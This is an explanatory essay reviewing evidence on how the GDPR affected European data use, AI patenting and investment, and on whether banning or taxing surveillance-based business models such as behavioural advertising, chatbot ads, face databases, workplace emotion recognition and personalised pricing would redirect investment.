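A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It must state its purpose in advance, keep to it, and use only the personal data that the purpose requires. People can ask a firm to show them their data, delete it or transfer it to another provider. Firms also have to assess risky uses beforehand, report breaches and keep records that prove they comply. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

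Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the evidence, stress that the law bans no particular use of data. It therefore makes using data harder more than it forbids it, though it effectively blocks a use if people refuse consent or the firm cannot reach them. Suppose an online shop collected addresses to deliver parcels and now wants to train a model that predicts what customers will buy. It has to check that the new purpose is lawful, and it may have to go back to its customers for consent. This is much easier with a method that learns from a few thousand records, or from artificial ones.

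In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) argues that European privacy law's rules on lawful use, accuracy and deletion are difficult or even impossible to apply to generative AI. Removing one person's data from a model that has already learned from it is much harder than deleting a customer's entry from a shop's database.

Few of these rules were entirely new, since the EU had had a data protection directive since 1995. The biggest change in 2018 was probably the size of the fines. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the effect of tightening existing privacy law.

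### Did firms collect less data?

A privacy law gives inventors a reason to use less data only if it makes data scarcer. On the web, the GDPR did so briefly. Research reviewed by Martin and von Grafenstein found that European websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside tools, such as trackers, just after May 2018, but nearly as many as before by the end of the year. On European news and media sites, the average number of cookies that outside companies placed on a European visitor's device fell from about 87 to 32, then rose to 58. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in tracking by outside companies.

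Many websites ask for consent with a banner designed to make people agree. Martin and von Grafenstein think this contradicts the spirit of the law, and arguably its wording, and that regulators have tolerated it. If they are right, these banners are a mild form of evasion, and advertisers have had little reason to develop less intrusive methods. People can still refuse, and between 5 and 15 per cent do.

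Medical researchers seem to have lost more. One Scandinavian research group reported spending "more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities", and staff at a large German university hospital were enthusiastic about sharing data but ended up sharing very little. These are individual accounts, and the main attempt at a statistical test, which concluded that clinical trials had left Europe, made no allowance for the pandemic. A Finnish study found that a national law, not the GDPR, had held back research using medical registers. Even so, it seems plausible that cautious public institutions gave up uses of data while advertisers carried on.

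According to MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated from firms' purchases of cloud computing that the GDPR raised the cost of storing data by roughly 20 per cent for firms in general. They assumed that when data becomes more expensive, a firm stores less of it relative to the computing it buys. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the law covers computing with personal data just as much as storing it, so it should not change the balance between the two. They also point out that storage fell most among manufacturers, who have less use for personal data than software firms do. Both objections are strong, so the 20 per cent figure deserves little weight.

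### Did inventors turn to AI that needs less data?

The most direct test comes from Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*. They studied AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021, and sorted them by how much data the method needs. The data-intensive group is deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from very many examples. The data-saving group has four parts:

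- rules-based systems, in which people write the rules;
- Bayesian methods, which start from explicit assumptions and update them as data arrives;
- transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another;
- synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that stand in for real ones.

Frey and colleagues then compared applicants more exposed to EU markets with less exposed ones, before and after the GDPR. The more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, a shift of about 1 per cent in each direction. The shift was larger for applicants based in the EU, whose data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5, according to a passage quoted in *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* If these are shares of an applicant's AI patents, an EU-based applicant with 30 data-saving patents in every 100 would have moved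 to about 32.

The law's effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. Worldwide, inventors shifted substantially from data-saving to data-intensive methods during the 2010s, so the law was working against a strong trend. Martin and von Grafenstein also note that American companies kept a wide lead in data-saving patents.

The study's design is better than a simple comparison of Europe with America because exposure to the law varied between applicants. But EU-based firms account for most of the shift, which complicates the interpretation because the GDPR also binds American firms that serve Europeans. Perhaps the American firms could train their models on data from elsewhere and so had less reason to change. Or perhaps something else happened in Europe around 2018 that affected only European firms.

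The amount of redirection also depends on whether transfer learning counts as data-saving AI. It reduces the data needed by the firm that adapts a model, but someone must first train that model, often on a great deal of data. If a European firm adapts an American language model to a new task, it needs little data of its own, but the data-intensive work continues in America. In that case, some of Europe's apparent shift to data-saving research is data-intensive work moving abroad.

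A survey of German firms suggests a different shift, from radical toward incremental innovation. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used answers from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data protection rules affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers reported no effect. Total innovation output did not change significantly, but the share of sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9 points.

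Blind and colleagues think the law made firms reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones. This resembles Porter's argument about waste, except that the law also hinders new products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms altered products to comply and the survey counted these changes as innovations. Firms that complained about the law also reported more incremental sales, which fits this second explanation better. The comparison also depends on managers' opinions, and a manager whose new product has failed may be more likely to blame the law.

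A study of 11 large American financial companies gives some support to the Porter reading. Those with more European business, and so more exposure to the GDPR, invested more in machine learning five years after the law took effect. The researchers argued that the law had forced the companies to organize their data, which AI also requires. But the sample is very small, and the companies could still use their American data under looser rules.

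The clearest new industry to come out of the GDPR is compliance software, which records consent, maps where a firm keeps personal data and handles requests to delete it. Several start-ups in the field have been valued at more than $1 billion, but American firms dominate it. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to strong demand in North America and to Europe's fragmented markets and weak venture capital. Porter and van der Linde expected early, strict rules to give a country's own firms a head start, but in this case the GDPR redirected effort mostly into American firms.

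The evidence suggests a small shift in Europe towards AI that needs less data, but it comes mainly from one working paper. That paper's data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT greatly increased demand for training data.

### Did Europe produce less AI?

Frey and colleagues also found that the GDPR appears to have reduced total AI patenting in the EU. Martin and von Grafenstein put the fall at 1.1 per cent, while Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau's *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (2025) estimated a loss ten times as large. Rydfors's student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, found no significant effect on the number or mix of patents. Tomić and Dragičević's comparison of European rules, published in July 2026, reports that AI patents grew faster in the EU than in the United States.

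| Study | Patents counted | Comparison | Result for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | AI applications from 57 countries, 2010–2021 | Applicants more and less exposed to EU markets | About 1 per cent fewer |
| Yoon and colleagues | 559,962 American AI patents from 48 countries, 2000–2019 | EU members and countries with looser privacy laws, before and after 2011 | About 10 per cent fewer |
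| Rydfors | AI patents from five countries, 2011–2021 | Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel | No significant effect |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Core AI applications to the European Patent Office | 2021 with the average for 2016–20 | Up 98 per cent, against 79 per cent in the US |

The estimate from Yoon and colleagues is the least convincing of the negative results. They date the GDPR to 2011, when a European data protection official published a plan for reform, because they argue that inventors respond to announcements. But the EU did not propose the law until 2012 or adopt it until 2016. Deep learning also took off after 2011, led by companies in the United States, which is in the comparison group. Yoon and colleagues did check that the two groups had moved in parallel before 2011, and they found similar effects when they used 2016 or 2018 instead. But a gap that appears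 with all three dates looks more like a long-running divergence than the effect of a law.

Their analysis also contains an error. They tested whether the effect varied with national culture, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores, and reported that affected countries with a low score for "indulgence" produced about 103 per cent fewer AI patents. A fall of more than 100 per cent is impossible. They had read a coefficient of −1.029 from a logarithmic model directly as a percentage, but it corresponds to a fall of about 64 per cent. Correcting the same mistake in their main result changes it only from 10.8 to 10.2 per cent.

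The faster European growth reported by Tomić and Dragičević is not evidence about the GDPR, because their 2016–2020 baseline includes years before and after the law took effect. They attribute the growth to the AI Act, but the Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021, and inventors must have done most of the research behind that year's patents before then.

Their direct test of the GDPR uses patents on privacy technology, which grew by 22.6 per cent in the EU and 47.4 per cent in the United States. They emphasise that no rule led to an absolute decline, but that is a very weak test in a growing field. If European patents would otherwise have grown as fast as American ones, the law left Europe with about 17 per cent fewer privacy patents than it would have had. The comparison reverses among patents filed by cross-border teams, and the synthetic control estimate could easily be due to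 chance, so neither the comparison nor the estimate settles the matter. They also warn that the EU and its comparison countries may not have been on parallel trends before the law.

The patent figures are poor evidence either way on whether privacy law changed AI research, because they measure privacy technology by two patent classes, computer security and cryptography. Those classes also cover passwords, secure payments and much else that firms would have developed without the GDPR. They may hardly include compliance software, where the law had its clearest effect.

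### Apps, investors and abandoned projects

Patents miss most new digital products, so economists have also looked at apps. According to Silicon Continent, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Although many of the lost apps may have been trivial, nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so losing half of new apps would presumably mean losing some good ones.

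Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, replied that the study had measured Google's own removals of apps, since Google was removing low-quality apps and changing its review process at about the same time. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise two further points from the reply. Apple's store showed no comparable loss of apps, and Europe accounts for less than 18 per cent of the revenue from apps on Google's store, so it would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the apps there. These are good reasons not to attribute most of the loss to the GDPR, though Kollnig and Binns concede that only Google has the data to settle the matter.

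The evidence on investment is stronger. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that after May 2018 the EU had 26.1 per cent fewer venture capital deals a month, relative to the United States, than earlier trends implied. Later work by Jia and others estimated the fall at 22 to 25 per cent. The fall was largest for young firms and those that relied heavily on data, and it came mainly from American investors. European venture investment still grew in absolute terms until 2021, so this fall, too, is relative to what would otherwise have been expected.

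The true loss was probably smaller than 26 per cent. An American investor who backs a firm in Boston instead of one in Berlin lowers the European figure and raises the American one, so the comparison counts the move twice. Private investment in AI also more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe. The GDPR is unlikely to explain most of that gap, but the comparison would still include it. Still, data-dependent firms lost the most, which suggests that the law played a part.

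The most negative evidence comes from surveys. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has asked companies every year whether the GDPR caused them to abandon an innovation project or not to start one. In 2019, 14 per cent said yes, and since 2020 the figure has ranged from 56 to 100 per cent. The economic research institute ZEW got milder answers in its 2019 survey, in which 35 per cent of firms said the law had complicated innovation, 40 per cent saw no effect and fewer than 5 per cent said it had helped. The share of firms in the information economy that said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 24 per cent in 2024. Firms can easily blame a law in a survey, and a figure of 100 per cent is hard to take literally. But the increase since 2020 suggests that effects measured up to 2021 may understate the later ones.

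None of these studies accounted for gains in privacy. According to ITPro's *GDPR "slowing innovation" in the Android app market, research claims*, Janssen and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have to include them.

### Is the law the reason Europe lags?

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that regulatory burden is one of the main reasons Europe trails the United States. On this view, paperwork uses up money that firms could have spent on research. He later called for a "radical simplification of the GDPR", especially for training AI models, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's data and AI rules in its Digital Omnibus package.

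Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a 2024 article that governments do not have to choose between digital regulation and innovation. She attributes Europe's lag mainly to other causes, such as capital markets that provide too little money for risky young firms. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) takes a similar view of the Commission's plan and questions whether weakening users' rights will help close the gap.

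In support of Bradford, Tomić and Dragičević calculate that regulation accounts for only 1.7 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. This is weak evidence about privacy law, because they measured regulation with an OECD index of how much a country's rules restrict competition in its product markets. The method is also hard to interpret, since the shares for the six causes they consider add up to about 155 per cent.

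Draghi and Bradford are partly answering different questions. Europe was behind in digital technology long before 2018, so the GDPR cannot be the original cause, and repealing it would not give Europe a venture capital industry like America's. But the law could still have widened the gap somewhat. Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most, but concluded that the law is significantly harming European innovation. To fix this, Martin would relax the rules on collecting and sharing data, while von Grafenstein thinks the law already permits much of what firms are afraid to do and would focus on making it clearer.

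Europe probably has somewhat less AI research and less investment in young, data-intensive firms than it would have had without the GDPR. The better-designed estimate of the loss in patents is about 1 per cent, up to 2021. The loss of investment was probably larger, and nobody has a good estimate for the years since 2021.

### Who gained from the law?

Frey and colleagues found that the GDPR strengthened the position of established companies in AI patenting. These companies' share of AI patenting had been rising worldwide during the 2010s anyway, but other evidence also suggests that the GDPR favored established companies. Blind and colleagues found that the shift away from radical innovation came mainly from small and young firms, and investors withdrew most from young ones.

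One reason is the large fixed cost of complying. A data management system that costs €100,000 takes 10% of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 million and 0.01% at a firm with sales of €1 billion. Established firms also pay something. Frey and Presidente found in an earlier study, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, that the law reduced the profits of companies that target European consumers by raising their costs.

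Another reason is consent. When a large telecoms company had to ask its customers for consent again, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57 to 72 per cent, because they knew the company and expected something in return. But only 3.5 per cent let it pass their data to others, and a new firm without customers needs data that other companies have collected. California's looser privacy law had a similar effect on firms that sell voice-based AI, such as voice assistants. After it passed, those with large stores of their own data gained more in customer satisfaction and financial performance.

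The finding on concentration is the best supported of the three, because studies of patents, investment, surveys and consent all show an effect in the same direction, though they differ on its size. Concentration may also help explain why the shift towards data-saving AI was so small. Firms with little data have the most reason to invent methods that need little, but the GDPR made it harder for many of them to raise money. Established companies with large stores of data had less reason to change. By contrast, when Congress limited car exhaust in 1970, outside suppliers such as Johnson Matthey gained a market and developed much of the technology.

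## Would banning surveillance-based AI business models redirect investment?

The GDPR made personal data harder to use, but it did not forbid any particular way of earning money from it. Some campaigners and economists want governments to ban business models such as selling advertisers access to people a platform has profiled, collecting photographs of faces and selling searches of them, selling employers software that monitors workers or is marketed as able to read their emotions, and using data about a customer to decide which price to show. All of these rely heavily on AI, but a ban would leave some firms with better alternatives than others. A platform that stops profiling its users can still sell advertising, whereas a company that identifies strangers from photographs has no obvious lawful version of its product.

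### Ban it or tax it?

Contextual advertising matches an ad to the page, such as golf clubs in a golf magazine. Behavioural advertising uses records of what a person did elsewhere to choose the ad, so a golf shop can reach the same golfer on a news site. Campaigners against "surveillance advertising" want to end only behavioural advertising. In January 2022 three Democrats in Congress, Anna Eshoo, Jan Schakowsky and Cory Booker, introduced a bill to ban it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for a ban two months later. Congress did not pass the bill.

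The EU partly restricts these business models through its Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from targeting ads at children or by sensitive traits such as religion and health. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2026 that would have stopped companies selling location, biometric and other sensitive data. He said the "categorical ban" went too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

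Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also an economist at MIT, prefer a tax. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, they propose taking 50 per cent of a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, to push platforms towards subscriptions. Johnson told Le Moel (2024), in *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future?*, that a ban would not work and that digital advertising should be treated like tobacco and junk food. He was objecting to a ban on all digital advertising, which goes much further than the campaigners propose.

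Paul Romer, another Nobel laureate in economics, published a proposal for a different tax in 2021. It would charge nothing on the first $5 billion of American digital advertising revenue and more than 70 per cent on revenue above $60 billion. A firm with $60 billion would owe about $22 billion, but if it split into two equal firms, they would owe $10 billion in total. A firm could therefore cut its bill by breaking up as well as by switching to subscriptions. Under the flat tax, the same firm would owe $29.75 billion, and splitting would save only $0.25 billion. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this because they think smaller platforms with the same business model would do the same harm.

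Both taxes also cover contextual ads, so a platform that stopped tracking people but kept advertising would still owe the tax. Suppose a large platform could earn 100 from behavioural ads, 70 from contextual ads or 45 from subscriptions. A ban on behavioural ads moves it to contextual ads. A 50 per cent tax on both kinds of ads leaves it with 50 from behavioural ads, 35 from contextual ads or 45 from subscriptions, so it pays the tax and keeps tracking. If subscriptions would earn 60, the tax moves it to subscriptions, while the ban still moves it to contextual ads. The tax could therefore leave investment where it is, or move it somewhere different from where a ban would.

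Johnson expects the tax to raise about $200 billion for the United States. That looks too high, because all American digital advertising came to $257.7 billion in 2023 by one estimate, and half of that is less than $130 billion. The tax would raise even less if it changed business models as intended.

### Why would a platform choose ads if subscriptions were better?

If people prefer free services with ads, a ban takes away something they chose. Acemoglu, Daniel Huttenlocher, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius examined this in a 2024 working paper, *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*. They compare a platform that charges for access with one that sells individually targeted ads. In their model, some users may not understand how the platform picks the ads they see. Advertisers can mislead these users, and the platform gets a share of the proceeds.

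A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A platform has 100 users who each value it at 10, so it can earn 1,000 from subscriptions. With targeted ads, 30 naive users each pay 60 for a product that is worth 15 to them and costs 20 to make. The seller makes 40 on each sale, or 1,200 in total, and may pay nearly all of it to the platform if it has to bid against rivals for the ad space. The platform therefore chooses ads. Each naive user gains 10 from the free service but loses 45 on the purchase, while the other 70 users each gain 10. The combined gain to users, seller and platform is 850 with ads and 1,000 with subscriptions.

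A ban would help the 30 and hurt the 70. It would also be a mistake if the product were worth 70 to its buyers and they would not have found it without the ads, since the ads would then produce 2,500. So the argument depends on whether targeted ads mostly mislead or mostly inform people, and the evidence on that is limited. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, reviews it. In one randomised experiment, ads worked best on people who were already likely to buy. The platform accounted for 4.35 per cent of the profit and charged the merchant about 8.12 per cent.

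### How much do free services depend on tracking?

The advertising industry's main argument is that targeted ads pay for free services, but estimates of how much cookies add to publishers' revenue vary widely. When Google disabled cookies for a random group of users, publishers' average revenue from those users fell by 52 per cent. A study of 42 million ad views found a fall of 24 per cent, and another, using one media company's data, found that cookies might add as little as 4 per cent.

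Moradi and colleagues point out that all such studies compare people whom advertisers can track with people whom they can't, while advertisers can choose between them. Suppose advertisers have 150 to spend and buy ten views of trackable people at 10 each and ten of untrackable people at 5 each. Comparing the two prices would suggest that losing tracking halves revenue. But if nobody were trackable and advertisers still spent 150, all twenty views would sell for 7.50 each and publishers would lose nothing. Advertisers might well spend less, so the loss from a general ban probably lies between zero and the measured figure.

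Limits on tracking in children's media come closest to a real ban. Google restricted behavioural tracking in children's apps on its store, and the affected games then received fewer new features and were more likely to disappear. After a settlement with American regulators, YouTube stopped tracking viewers of videos made for children. Channels that made children's videos then posted fewer videos, and 42 per cent of those that had also made other videos stopped making children's videos entirely. Creators moved to other audiences, leaving less for children, much as China's tutoring companies moved into online retail.

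Moradi and colleagues reply that much of the lost material may have been poor, and that advertising to children has doubtful social value. That is plausible, but the studies did not measure quality well enough to settle it. Under a general ban, creators also could not switch to an adjacent audience with higher-paying ads, so fewer would leave.

### Apple's rule on tracking

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Developers had to comply to reach iPhone users, so the rule is a useful test of what a legal restriction might do.

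Advertisers who relied on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost the most. Their click-through rates fell by 37 per cent, and a French competition decision cites a 39.4 per cent fall in revenue for the companies most dependent on Meta. Moradi and colleagues note that these companies were a subset of smaller firms, that the loss was missed growth, and that firms able to move their advertising elsewhere did not lose revenue. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the rule would cost it about $10 billion that year.

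The number of apps in Apple's store fell at first, then rose above its earlier level. This is hard to reconcile with predictions that free apps would collapse, though the number might have grown faster without the rule. Reinhold Kesler, an economist who compared Apple's store with Google's, found that apps shifted somewhat towards charging their users.

The rule was much less successful at reducing surveillance. Apple counts it as tracking when a company combines its own data with data from other companies, so a company with a lot of data about its own users can keep using it. Meta rebuilt its ad targeting with machine learning, and its revenue rose by 16 per cent in 2023 after falling by 1 per cent in 2022. In a 2022 study of 1,759 apps, Kollnig and colleagues found that apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and that some had begun to evade the rule by recognising phones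 from their technical characteristics. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had applied the rule.

Much of the investment therefore went into making better use of firms' own data, and large platforms had the most data. A ban modelled on Apple's rule would probably have the same result. To push platforms towards contextual ads, lawmakers would also have to restrict profiling based on a firm's own records.

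Europe's experience with subscriptions is not much more encouraging. After courts and regulators narrowed Meta's legal grounds for using personal data in advertising, the company offered Europeans an ad-free subscription in November 2023. It treated people who did not pay as having agreed to personalised ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to offer an equivalent service that used less data.

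### Google's replacement for cookies

Google's Privacy Sandbox shows what can happen to a substitute when the threat to remove the original technology disappears. Advertisers track people across websites with third-party cookies, small files that outside companies place in a browser. In 2019 Google began designing replacements. One had the browser work out a person's broad interests and share only a few topics with advertisers. In January 2020 Google said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years, which gave the advertising industry a reason to adopt the replacements.

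Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies from Chrome three times. In July 2024 it abandoned the plan and said it would let users choose whether to allow the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped plans for a new prompt offering that choice. In October 2025 it retired most of its Privacy Sandbox technologies, citing low adoption.

The order of events fits the idea that the alternative depended on the threat of losing cookies. While cookies remained available, an advertiser who switched gave up better data and got nothing in return. Car emission patents followed a similar pattern when Congress postponed its limits. But adoption was already weak before July 2024, and there are other explanations. Competitors feared that the design would strengthen Google's own advertising business, and Britain's competition regulator had been supervising the plan since 2022 for that reason. With one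 company and no comparison group, the case is decent evidence that the threat was necessary but little evidence on whether keeping it would have been enough. It also suggests that a company with a large advertising business is a poor choice to regulate advertising.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the company says they help pay for the free version. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Some agencies have complained that they see no results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

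Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and then advertisers' bids compete in an auction. Advertisers can also send OpenAI data on who went on to buy, to measure whether the ads worked. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps them away from conversations in which people are emotionally vulnerable (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

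An ad that a chatbot bases on the current conversation is contextual in the usual sense, so a ban that covered only tracking across websites would leave it legal. Yet people tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, often in more detail than their browsing history would reveal. If a ban on behavioural advertising moved money from websites to chatbots, the result could be regrettable substitution, in which the replacement is at least as harmful as what was banned. Lawmakers could avoid this by restricting what a firm may infer about a person, whatever the source of the data.

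At present OpenAI could replace its advertising income fairly easily. That income, $1 billion a year, is about $1 for each of its more than a billion weekly users, while a subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year. Converting one free user in 240 would therefore make up for the lost ads. OpenAI also sells to businesses, and its competitor Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads. But OpenAI presumably expects its ads to earn far more in future, and it might offer free users less if a ban prevented that. People who cannot afford a subscription would be the most likely to lose out, as small savers did after Britain banned commissions.

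Path dependence makes a technology more expensive to redirect the longer it has developed. Microsoft was already showing ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, but ChatGPT's ads are less than a year old, and the tools and habits that support such advertising are still forming. A restriction now would probably redirect more investment, at a lower cost, than the same restriction in ten years.

### What the EU has already banned

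Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character, where this leads to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them;
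- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric data in real time for policing, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

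Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for AI practices banned by the EU. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to extend the bans to AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent, which would ban a harmful product rather than a way of earning money from data.

The effect on research is still unknown. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so researchers won't have a full count of applications from the ban's first year until the second half of 2027. Two of the eight banned practices matter most for business models, and both have a history from before the ban.

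### Face databases and the case of Clearview

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media. A customer uploads a picture of a face and gets back matching pictures with links to their sources. Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview there in 2020.

The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals access to its database, a restriction that applies nationwide. It also agreed not to serve Illinois state and local government, including the police, for five years. It kept its other government customers, including police in other states and federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Clearview had already told the court in 2020 that it would close its private accounts, so the settlement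 mostly made permanent a change that the lawsuit had prompted.

There was some redirection. Clearview planned to sell companies its matching software without the database, so that they could check the faces of customers who had consented. But a bank that uses the software to confirm a customer's identity is buying a different service, one that cannot identify a stranger in the street. Police can get part of what Clearview offers by searching photographs of people they have already arrested, but private firms have no equivalent.

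Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview more than €90 million in total under the GDPR, but the company has no office in the EU and disputed their power over it. The AI Act's ban covers Clearview's method but faces the same problem. A company with its servers, staff and customers in America can ignore a European ban as long as it doesn't want European business.

The people in the photographs have received little. Clearview could not afford a normal payout in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement giving them a 23 per cent stake in the company. They will get more if its sales of face searches grow.

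### Emotion recognition and monitoring at work

Some firms gave up emotion recognition before any ban. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces after EPIC, an American privacy group, complained to regulators in 2019, but continued to analyse what they said. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew features that guessed people's emotions from their faces, partly because scientists doubted that they worked. If researchers find that European firms invested less in emotion recognition after 2025, they will need to separate the law's effect from this earlier decline.

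The EU ban on software that infers workers' emotions is narrow. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to analyse how angry its customers sound, but not how its employees feel, so a supplier can still sell the same software for use on customers. It can also easily relabel a tool for monitoring workers as a safety product. The ban will probably stop suppliers from openly selling European employers software that rates their staff's moods. There is no obvious technical substitute, though employers can still ask staff how they feel.

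Other worker monitoring, such as counting keystrokes or tracking location, is still mostly legal. American states are choosing disclosure over bans. Colorado's revised AI law will make employers tell workers which AI tools guide hiring, promotion and firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026), and California and New York City already require some disclosure. Colorado's legislature also passed a bill against setting wages from personal data, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. Job applicants who learn that software will rank them can rarely go elsewhere, so disclosure gives suppliers little reason to build different products.

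### Personalised prices

Surveillance pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. An investigation cited by the New York City Council found that the retailer Target's app priced a television at $499 when the shopper was inside the store and $599 when the shopper was in its car park (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). Several American states and cities acted against the practice in 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* (2026) describes the early laws, and Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) describes the most recent.

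| Place | Position in 2026 | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since 1 October | Large food shops and grocery delivery services may not use personal data to raise a customer's price |
| Connecticut | Governor signed in May | Shops may not set prices using data from tracking, location or biometric tools; other firms must disclose increases |
| Colorado | Governor vetoed in June | Prices and wages set from personal data |
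| New York State | Legislature passed in June; governor has until the end of the year | Almost all businesses, and firms that supply the data |
| New Jersey | Governor signed in July | Groceries, with a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels |
| Seattle | Signed in October | A ban similar to New York City's |
| New York City | Council passed in November | Businesses online and in stores |

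Polis objected that many people in Colorado would lose discounts, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. A ban can leave customers better or worse off. Suppose an item costs a shop 6, and one customer will pay 12 while another will pay only 8. With personal prices, the shop sells to both. With a single price, it earns most by charging 12, and the second customer goes without. But if three customers will pay 8, the shop earns more by charging everyone 8, and the first customer saves 4.

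Some states ban only price increases, to protect discounts. But a discount for some customers means a higher price for the rest. If Target made $599 its standard price and gave shoppers in the store a "discount" of $100, it would charge the same prices as before. Maryland's law is open to this relabelling, and it also allows higher prices when customers consent, as Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026) explains. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, complained of "industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement.

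New York City's fines are better designed for deterrence. The city can charge up to $1,000 for each illegal sale. At that maximum, a shop that gains $100 by overcharging for a television loses money if the city catches more than one sale in ten. On groceries, where the gain might be 50 cents, the threshold is one sale in 2,000. But illegal sales are hard to catch, because an inspector who sees two prices cannot tell whether personal data caused the difference.

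The effects of these laws will also be hard to measure. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* notes that nobody knows how widely grocers had adopted such pricing, and many of the companies accused of using it deny doing so. If few firms used it, the bans will mainly prevent future investment. A Consumer Reports analyst expects some firms to change their prices nationwide rather than maintain separate systems.

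Schwartz (2026), writing for the EFF in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, treats personalised pricing as one product of a wider collection of browsing and location data. A ban on one use of that data leaves a company free to sell it for another, unless the ban also covers the sale, as New York State's bill does for data meant for pricing.

### Where is a substitute ready?

The four conditions drawn from the historical cases lead to different conclusions about these businesses. The scores are judgements and assume a ban in one large jurisdiction, such as the EU or the United States.

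| Business model | Reachable alternative | Credible, lasting enforcement | Few places to escape to | Sets results, not methods | Likely outcome of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural ads on websites and apps | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Shift to contextual ads and subscriptions, or to firms' own data if the ban allows it |
| Ads in chatbots | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | More subscriptions; a smaller free service |
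| Face databases built without consent | No | Partly | No | No | Private use ends; government use continues where it is legal |
| Emotion recognition at work | No | Partly | Partly | No | Open use ends; some relabelling as safety tools |
| Other worker monitoring | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Much evasion, since employers control the evidence |
| Personalised prices | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Uniform prices and open discounts; some relabelling |

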